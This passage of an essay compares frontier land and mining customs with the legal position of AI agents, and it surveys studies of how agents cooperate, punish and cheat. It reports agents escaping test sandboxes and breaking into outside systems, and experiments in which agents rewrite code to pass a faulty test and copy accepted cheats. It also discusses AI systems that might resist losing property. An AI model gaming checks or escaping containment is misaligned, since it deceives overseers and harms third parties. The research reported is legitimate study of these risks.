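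The cost to the Treasury is harder to judge. Claimants at Burlington paid $1.25 an acre even without the Act, because nobody dared bid against them. Where clubs were strong, the Act added little to what their members had already taken. It also offered the same price to settlers who had no club.

An act of 1866 opened federal mineral land to exploration and made miners' local rules binding wherever they did not conflict with federal law. The General Mining Law of 1872 then set national limits. A miner who found a vein of ore could claim up to 1,500 feet along it and keep the claim by doing $100 of work a year. If he missed a year, somebody else could take it over, so Congress had in effect legalized claim jumping in such cases. He could also buy the land for $5 an acre.

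### Case by case in Colorado

In 1861, a single set of territorial courts replaced Denver's four rival legal systems. According to Colorado Lawyer (2026), the new courts existed mostly on paper at first but were working as intended by the time Colorado became a state in 1876. Miners who were used to governing themselves clashed with the authorities for decades.

These courts faced an awkward choice. Suppose a miner staked a claim in 1862, recorded it in his district's book and built a mill. In 1870 a rival argues that the claim is void because the miner never filed it with a public office. If the court agrees, anyone with an old claim could lose it. If the court always prefers the district's book, miners have little reason to file, and judges have to learn the customs of every district.

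In *Private Ordering as the Foundation for Frontier Law* (2019), the legal scholar Eric Alston studied how the Colorado Supreme Court dealt with this problem between 1868 and 1895. At first the judges followed local custom closely, but they relied on it less over time. Throughout, they tended to accept the decisions of the local land office, despite its documented failings. Alston argues that both practices eased the change of systems, because following custom protected miners who had relied on the old rules, and accepting the land office's decisions rewarded those who filed under the new ones.

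The explanation is plausible, since fewer miners each year would have depended on custom alone. But cases that reach a supreme court are a poor sample of all disputes, and they cannot show what harm a different approach would have done. Trusting an unreliable office probably caused some honest miners to lose their claims.

Colorado Revised Statutes' *Proof of customs and regulations admitted* (2026) still requires courts to decide mining cases by the customs of the district, unless those customs conflict with state or federal law. Its wording closely follows an 1851 California statute drafted by Stephen Field, later a U.S. Supreme Court justice.

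### Baker's farm

In the spring of 1857 a man named Baker settled on a quarter-section near Omaha, in Nebraska Territory, and built a house. The Omaha Claim Club, which had between 100 and 200 members, defended claims of 320 acres whether or not the claimant lived in the area. One member, a New Yorker named Pierce, claimed Baker's land under the club's rules. He and several others threatened to hang or drown Baker unless he agreed to hand over the land once he had bought it. Baker bought it under the Preemption Act on August 10. The men came back the same day, and he signed a deed without payment. Pierce let him stay on as a tenant.

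Baker could hardly have asked local officials for help. The summary preceding the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Baker v. Morton* lists the county sheriff, the mayor, the secretary of the territory and both land officers among the club's leaders. It also describes how members dealt with a stubborn settler by tying a rope around his neck, throwing him into the Missouri River and pulling him out, repeating this until he gave in. Most members of Nebraska's first legislature also belonged to claim clubs, and they had voted to legalise 320-acre claims in defiance of the federal limit.

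Pierce later borrowed $5,000 from Morton, a New York banker, and did not repay it all. Morton sued and won a judgment, which gave him a claim on Pierce's land, including Baker's farm. Baker went to court in September 1860 to have the deed cancelled. A territorial court ruled for Morton, and so did a federal court after Nebraska became a state. The Supreme Court decided Baker's final appeal on April 3, 1871, more than thirteen years after the threats. The printed report is dated December 1870, which is when the Court's term began.

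They ruled unanimously for Baker. A contract requires consent, and a man who signs to save his life has not consented, even if nobody has touched him. The deed was therefore void. Morton had lent money in good faith, but a creditor with a judgment can take only what his debtor owns, and Pierce had no right to the farm. The U.S. Supreme Court had decided a nearly identical case, *Brown v. Pierce*, two terms earlier.

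The ruling was narrower than it may sound. The justices did not outlaw claim clubs or their registers, and they enforced a title that Baker held under the Preemption Act, itself a squatters' rule. Field, who was on the Court by then, could consistently tell judges to respect miners' customs about boundaries while rejecting a deed signed under threat of drowning. The ruling cannot have ended the club, which had disbanded by 1860.

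### Did private order depend on the law to come?

Many land claims were valuable only because people expected the government to honour them. In the earlier example, a squatter paid $200 for a farm worth $550, a gain of $350. A buyer who was sure of getting the farm for $200 would pay up to $350 for the claim. If he thought the chance was even, he would pay up to $175. Settlers had good reason to be hopeful, because Congress kept forgiving squatters. Murtazashvili stresses that club members eventually needed title from the state, which the clubs could not grant themselves.

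The best evidence against this view comes from the gold fields. Robert Petch and his partner sold their hole for $150 in 1848, eighteen years before the first federal mining law. The buyer can't have been paying for a future title, since he would probably have dug out the gold within weeks. Miners in the Brazilian Amazon and Benin respected one another's holes under similar rules. The evidence is weaker after 1851, when Californian judges began to apply miners' customs, because a miner may then have followed his district's code partly because he expected a court to enforce it.

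The expectation of state law seems to have mattered most for long-lived property. For a surface claim that a miner could work out in a month, it was enough that neighbours left it alone while he was there. A farm or a deep mine needed protection for decades, and its owner had to be able to leave it, borrow against it or sell it to a stranger. Morriss's claim in *Hayek & Cowboys* that private rules were a complete substitute for state law therefore fits surface mining fairly well but land clubs badly.

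The same expectation also caused disorder at Fort Dodge and on the Californian ranches. People who expect a government to reward whoever is in possession have reason to take as much as they can before the government arrives.

### Rules that outlived their makers

The General Mining Law of 1872 is still in force, and its terms still favor miners over the public. Companies that mine gold on federal land under it pay no federal royalty. In 1994 the Interior Department had to sell a mining company about 1,950 acres in Nevada for less than $10,000, although the ground held an estimated $10 billion in gold. Later that year Congress barred new applications to buy such land, but it has kept the ban in place through annual spending bills and has never repealed the right to buy. The article *Natural Resource Property Customs* points out that turning a community's customs into legislation does not necessarily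 benefit everyone it affects.

Miners' customs also shaped western water law, under which the first person to use a river's water has the first right to it. Suppose a farm has an 1880 right to 100 units of water and a town has a 1920 right to 50. If the river carries only 110 units in a dry year, the farm takes its full 100 and the town gets 10.

Such rules are hard to repeal because people have paid for what they own under them. The farm's buyer paid more for land with an 1880 right, so he stands to lose a lot if the rules change, while each resident of the town would gain only a little. When Congress repealed the Preemption Act in 1891, it stopped new claims but let settlers keep the land they already owned.

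### Who is bound by an AI agent's deal?

AI agents operate where states already exist, so courts have plenty of law to apply to an agent's contract. The difficulty is deciding which person the contract binds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline chatbot's statements about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making other businesses bear the cost of policies their chatbots invented.

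Software can form a contract under American statutes, but it has no legal obligations of its own. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, considers this the main problem with agents' digital wallets, because an agent can move money without becoming legally responsible for what it does. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes American law in the same way.

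According to Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, there is an apparent consensus that AI agents do not qualify as agents under the law of agency, which applies to lawyers and brokers. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American restatement of agency law, explains why in a 2026 article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes loyalty to the principal and must pay for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. An AI agent has no legal capacity to consent, owe loyalty or hold assets, and DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user".

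If the agent is a tool, the user is liable for what it does. DeMott would still borrow two ideas from agency law. The first is apparent authority, which binds a principal who has led others to believe that an agent may act for him. Under this rule, a travel company could not escape a purchase by revealing that it had secretly instructed its agent not to make it. Mik considers the rule unnecessary, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. Apparent authority also depends on what the other side believed about two separate parties, and Mik thinks it would be even harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other.

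DeMott also borrows the rule that a principal is treated as knowing what his agent knows. If the travel company's agent had read a warning that 3,000 opening hours were missing, the company could not plead ignorance on the ground that no employee had seen it. This would spare the data company the difficulty of proving that an employee knew. Mik objects that the rule was made for human knowledge. The rule is easy enough to apply to a warning in the agent's log, but the agent's model also contains a vast amount of information that nobody can readily extract, and it would be harsh to treat a small business as knowing all of it.

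Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that courts should not simply treat software as a human agent. They use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. Much of their solution relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. For example, critics fear that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria's API could refuse any order of more than twenty until a person confirmed it, so no court would have to decide who pays for the excess.

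Desai and Riedl also find that computer scientists have paid little attention to loyalty, which forbids a human agent from secretly serving someone else's interests. An AI agent could follow every instruction about dates and price and still steer its user to hotels that pay its developer a commission. Desai and Riedl want developers to include loyalty in training, and they want agents to explain planned actions so that users can prevent mistakes.

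These measures would prevent many disputes but would not settle the rest. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the principal in the earlier warehouse example is probably bound by the ten-year lease, even if he did not expect it. A registered principal would be bound too, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that the law would keep to this rule, since even strict liability for defective products has exceptions for events a manufacturer could not foresee. Their other option is legal personhood for the agent, backed by assets a court could seize.

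Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, defend legal personhood as a practical device that implies nothing about an agent's moral status. They compare agents with ships, which maritime law has long held liable in their own right because the owners might be far away or unknown. A ship is valuable and has to come into port, where a court can hold it, but an agent can leave its debts behind by moving its money and its model to a new identity. Chaffer and colleagues therefore propose non-transferable credentials that would keep an agent's liabilities attached to it.

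### Amazon against Perplexity

A major American ruling on AI agents in 2026 concerned access to a website. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

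On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's central finding that it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers". This is close to DeMott's view, since the court attributed the access to the person using the software. The result helps developers, but it may expose users to liability. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the hard part is working out which person did the accessing.

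The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws, not whether anyone had broken a contract with Amazon. They sent the case back for further proceedings (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also relied on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots to Perplexity, receives directions in return and, in the opinion's words, "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). A court might reason differently about an agent that runs for a week on a budget and chooses its own suppliers.

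Amazon's case also exposes a weakness in Desai and Riedl's plan. Limits in an API restrain only agents that use it, and Perplexity's assistant used the same pages as human customers.

### When nobody asked for the break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models attacked three organisations. According to Techdirt, some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

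The Ninth Circuit's approach offers little help here, because no user had asked for a break-in. The hacking statute requires intentional access, and Techdirt reports a general view that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent when no human decided to break in. Robert Morris was convicted under the same law after his 1988 computer worm did far more damage than he had meant, but he had released it on purpose. The victims might still be able to sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

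European officials may act first. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies about the incidents. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies, so there was no formal case as of early December.

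Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Under that argument, the developer would have a duty before anything goes wrong, so nobody would have to find a person who intended the break-in. If the exemption covers these tests, the Act will protect outsiders less from an agent in testing than from the same agent on sale.

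### Should AI systems own property?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go much further than Hadfield and Koh. They would let powerful future AI systems with their own goals make contracts, hold property and sue, chiefly to protect humans. They argue that without these rights, humans and such systems would each do best to destroy or permanently disable the other, even if the losses were great. According to a summary on the Institute for Law & AI's site, corporations and nation-states already have these rights.

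To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, an AI system that owns nothing, and that humans may shut down at any time, might value peace at 5. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of gaining it 100 is worth 10 on average, so it attacks. If it could sell its work and keep the proceeds, peace might be worth 20, and it would do better to trade. Humans would also lose a trading partner by attacking it. But the system has to believe that humans will pay what they promised, which is why Salib and Goldstein would let it go to court.

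Property could also make the system more dangerous. If it used its savings to buy enough computing power to raise its chance of success to three in ten, an attack would be worth 30, while peace would still be worth only 20. The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses several other difficulties, including whether reputation could serve the same purpose without legal rights, and how to tell one AI from another. A system with a million dollars could copy itself, and the law would have to determine which copy owned the money. The interview also covers whether companies could profit from building AIs with rights. A developer that spent a billion dollars on a system would want a share of its earnings, and a large enough share would leave the system with little reason to keep the peace.

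Salib and Goldstein also argue, in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, that property and contract rights for very capable AI systems would provide a basis for better economic outcomes. Desai and Riedl answer that agents are software, so designers should restrict what agents can do instead of managing them with rewards and penalties. That is persuasive for an agent that buys restaurant data, because it has no savings and may not care about money. It is less persuasive for the systems Salib and Goldstein describe, because their argument starts from the possibility that designers will fail to control those systems.

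Giving AI systems property rights would be hard to reverse if it proved a mistake. Bills to make mining companies pay a royalty on federal land have failed repeatedly, and AI systems might own a wider range of property than those companies do. They could hire lawyers and lobbyists to defend it, and might resist in other ways if they expected to lose it. Legislators who wanted to try granting these rights could cap what a system may own and let the law lapse after five years unless they renewed it. But a system that expected to lose everything when the law lapsed would have much less to gain from peace as that date approached.

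## What AI agents do when they must police one another

Land clubs and merchant communities depended on people who kept rules even to their own disadvantage and made an effort to act when others broke them. Sixty men in Johnson County gave up a morning to defend one neighbour's plot. Researchers have put groups of AI agents in situations that call for similar behaviour. The agents could copy a teammate's cheating or refuse to, pay to punish a free rider, leave fish in a shared lake, or hand over goods they could have kept.

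### How one cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each recorded beforehand. Each agent had to write a program and could check it against a set of tests, one of which was wrong. If the right answer was 8, the faulty test might expect 7, so a correct program would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to write ABORT and explain why if they could not finish honestly. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by adding a line that returned 7 for that one input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

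About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds and gave each team a shared file showing the code every teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

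A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so the agents seem to have responded to what the checker would accept.

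Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and 96% copied it when it was labelled "accepted". When agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw those cheats in the file, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated.

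One reason is that every honest program failed the faulty test, and the cheat in the file showed agents how to pass it. The Iowa land club taught nobody a new method when it pulled down Crawford's cabin, since everybody already knew how to move onto another man's land. Unlike Crawford, Vaid's agents lost nothing when a checker rejected their work, so the experiments are weak evidence about how agents would respond to a real penalty. They do suggest that a shared record should list who cheated without showing how, as the judge's book does in Milgrom and colleagues' model. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

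Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the others that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid chose the first cheater but did not control who cheated afterwards, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the ones that changed only a label.

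It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the old agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up early. When the file had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate do so, but only 18 of 84 did after a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule. When the file showed six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the automatic tests had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

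The experiment had a model write these warnings from a fixed prompt, so they don't show that an agent would choose to warn anyone. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents did report a cheat to their group but had no means of stopping it.

Seeing an accepted cheat made cheating more common in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. A single accepted cheat on file raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may be less reliable police. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

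### Who pays to punish

Vaid's agents had no way to punish a cheat, and a cheat took nothing from its teammates. Economists study punishment with a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, including those who contributed nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of this game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the seven, so if everyone contributed everything, each agent got back 32 tokens.

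If an agent keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs, it gives up only about 4.6 tokens, its own share of what its contribution would have earned, so it gains 15.4. Each round, agents could choose to join a group that allowed sanctions, where each member had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. If all six contributors spend one token each on punishing the free rider, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do, it loses 15 and is still slightly better off than if it had contributed.

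The experimenters compared their agents with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 study by Gürerk and colleagues.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
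| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The Llama agents contributed as much as people and hardly ever punished. No Llama agent ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so they had nobody to punish, and the game did not test how they would respond to a determined free rider. Agents built on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. One explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the experimenters could afford only one run each for two of the reasoning models.

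Newer work confirms that the willingness to punish varies between models, and shows that punishment can reduce cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, with and without the option of paying 1 point to take 3 from another player. In human experiments this option raises contributions. Among the nine models that allowed a comparison, it lowered final contributions in four, in one case by more than half of each agent's endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

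The agents may have been punishing the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that agents often punished the highest contributors, although the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors. Punishing generous agents gives them a reason to stop being generous. The study also found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next, whereas human free riders often retaliate against the people who punished them. Agents like these would be less likely to start a feud such as the one in Shelby County, but that would be of little benefit if they punished honest agents.

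The review *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. When some agents leave the punishing to others, one remedy is to punish anyone who lets a cheat go. The review also describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents were able to develop this rule by themselves. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs almost all of them cheated and they punished those who punished cheating.

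### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, resembles the crowding in Umbeck's ravine. Several agents fish in one lake for up to twelve months and can talk between catches. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version where the agents can't talk, the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. The fish left after each catch double, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

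If five agents each take 10 units of fish a month from a lake that holds 100, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the agents can fish indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 instead, the group takes 60 and leaves 40, which grow to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, so in the third month the lake holds less than the 60 units the agents want. The other four can save the lake by taking less, but then they lose fish because the fifth takes too much.

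Most groups in the original experiment depleted the lake's fish. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models survived more often, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. Poor reasoning is not the whole explanation, however, because better models have not solved the problem.

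Newer models have not cooperated reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested them in a version of GovSim built around self-government. In one set of runs, groups lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.2 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but only 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. All eight models averaged fewer than two survivors. These results can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because the game was changed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites further experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

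In most of these games, each agent is told how its catch affects its score. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, 2025) removed the explicit scores and let agents copy successful neighbours and watch and punish one another. Some models still sustained cooperation much better than others.

### Reputation against contracts

The rules of the game might give agents a reason to restrain themselves when they otherwise would not. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Every agent was told to maximise its own points.

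In a single game with no further arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o cheated nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The arrangements then worked as follows:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and can see a new partner's recent conduct. In a fuller version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
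- **Mediation:** players may hand their move to a third party with a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone has delegated.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The next table gives the average results on a scale from 0% (everyone cheats) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
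|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% |
| Reputation | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, repetition and reputation could have brought full cooperation. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheats gains 1 point now but can lose 1 in every later round, and agents could expect four more rounds on average. Under reputation, the agents punished cheats by cheating 80–100% of partners who had cheated in the previous round. But they failed to reward honesty, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They thus favoured newcomers, although in Friedman and Resnick's model newcomers have to be worse off than established members, or a cheat gains by changing its name.

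More information did not help either, which fits Almendares's view that traders do not need a partner's full history. But the gap between 32% and 23% is small compared with the variation between games, so it may be due to chance.

The two most successful arrangements, mediation and contracts, relied on the game's software, which monitored every move and carried out the mediators' plans and the contracts without cost or error. Real markets have no such enforcer. When agents had to rely on one another, they did fairly well with partners they would meet again and badly with strangers.

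Tewolde and colleagues calculated how competition would affect the agents if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, the agents' share of the possible gain rose to 99% or more. With no arrangement, it fell from 7% to 2%, because the models that sometimes cooperated scored worse and disappeared. The researchers could not do this calculation for reputation.

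### A market with cheats in it

Games with two choices leave out most of what happens in a market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for two it needed therefore had a net gain of 4. In any trade, the agent receiving an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing.

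The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. They repeated this under eight sets of rules and added up the average gain of the honest agents.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no planted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links with cheats and seek new partners | 339 | 1,352 |
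| A regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee of 1 | 206 | 852 |
| Paying 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so differences of one or two hundred in the total may be due to chance. They later ran the mediated market again with six kinds of saboteur, and the total ranged from 1,350 to 1,773. It was highest with saboteurs whose attempts to do harm accidentally helped trade.

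The poor result for punishment is harder to dismiss. Ng and Shen explain it by free riding, since each agent would rather let others pay to punish. But free riding alone would have left the agents with about the same gains as when they could only send messages. They gained far less than that even in the first 50 rounds, before any planted cheat had arrived, so they may have been wasting their gains on hurting one another. After round 50, the test was also unfair to punishment, because the planted cheats followed fixed instructions and no penalty could have made them stop.

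Cutting links, which is a boycott by one trader at a time, came second. The boycotter loses little if other partners are available. Contracts did worse than having no special rules, although they had come first in *CoopEval*. Agents had to propose, sign and perform them, and many refused or let them expire. Of the 3,330 contracts that fell due, the agents broke 708 and incurred the penalty.

Mediation worked well in both studies, but the conditions were easy. The mediator charged nothing and swapped goods that both sides could count. Mediation would have been much less useful to the travel company that bought 10,000 restaurant entries, because somebody would still have had to check the opening hours.

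The most damaging saboteurs attacked trust between honest agents. They mentioned a real trade recorded on the public ledger, then added a claim about a partner's motives that nobody could check, such as that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also sent a stream of tempting offers. Over the next fifty rounds, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, and the honest agents' total gain fell by 13.3%.

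A larger simulated market from Microsoft suggests that many agents would not consult such a record anyway. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for up to 100 customers bought meals or building work from agents for 300 invented businesses. When three businesses made offers to the same customer in one test, every model strongly favoured the first offer, accepting it 60–100% of the time. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, honest trade depends on each merchant asking about his partner before they deal, which a buyer that takes the first acceptable offer has little time to do.

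Some businesses in the simulation claimed awards they had never won or falsely warned that nearby rivals had given customers food poisoning. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and some attacks diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. False accusations could therefore lead agents to boycott an honest seller, although the simulation did not test this. It also had no refunds or ratings, and businesses could not take payment without delivering, so it does not show how agents respond to a broken promise.

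### Inventing property in the laboratory

In all these experiments, the software records who owns what. An agent in Ng and Shen's market can cheat a partner out of goods, but it never has to work out whether the goods belonged to the partner. Gold miners in 1848 had to work out who owned what, and economists have put human volunteers in a similar position.

Kimbrough summarises several of these studies. In an experiment he ran with Smith and Wilson, people could steal from one another at no cost, yet they developed property conventions that let them specialise and exchange. Jaworski and Wilson found that such conventions formed more easily when people could move and form their own groups. In Powell and Wilson's harsher setting, only some people overcame the temptation to plunder.

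The freedom to leave seems to have helped both people and AI agents, judging by how well cutting links worked in Ng and Shen's market. But all the experiments with AI agents described here began with owners already in place, so they don't show whether agents would come to respect a claim of "I was here first" on their own.

### Have the models read the answers?

Language models' training data includes a great deal about these games, including how people usually play them. Bin Tareaf looked for signs that models were recalling this material by changing the payoffs in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but people still tend to refuse offers below about a third of the points. The altered version gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder should have refused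 any offer below 40.

Only one of the twelve models did so. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to how people usually respond and lowered its score. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did by the last. An agent that has learned how such games begin may look cooperative in a short test and then behave differently later.

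Small changes in the prompt can matter as much as the rules. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Instructions can also push agents towards cheating. Ng and Shen told their agents that they had "no obligation to cooperate". A company might not say that to an agent that deals with its regular suppliers.

The findings that held most widely are that recent models cheat in one-off games, that an accepted cheat encourages copying, and that buyers' agents favour the first offer. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the copying. How much agents punish, whom they punish and whether punishment helps depend on the model.

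Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no experiment has yet produced a real society of agents, which would need many autonomous members with their own objectives, interacting over time under shared rules. Vaid's networks were large but had no conflicts of interest among their members, while Ng and Shen studied only 18 traders, whose interests did conflict. Few of the experiments lasted long enough for a good reputation to become valuable, and points in a game are worth nothing to an agent or its principal.

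Some evidence comes from pricing programs rather than agents built on language models. Hadfield and Koh report that independent programs in repeated simulated markets have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite similar evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, after many adopted automatic pricing in 2017. The programs had no contract or court to hold them to high prices. Punishing any program that cut its price could keep prices high, but Hadfield and Koh also cite Abada and Lambin's simpler explanation that the programs had not experimented enough to discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

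## Where the frontier comparison fails for AI agents

On the frontier, a person who broke a rule usually suffered for it himself. Crawford lost his cabin, and a medieval merchant who cheated risked his livelihood. An AI agent has no body, home or livelihood to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that an agent faces no meaningful consequence for breaking a contract "beyond termination". Termination deters only an agent whose training or instructions give it a reason to keep running.

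### Punishing an agent that has nothing

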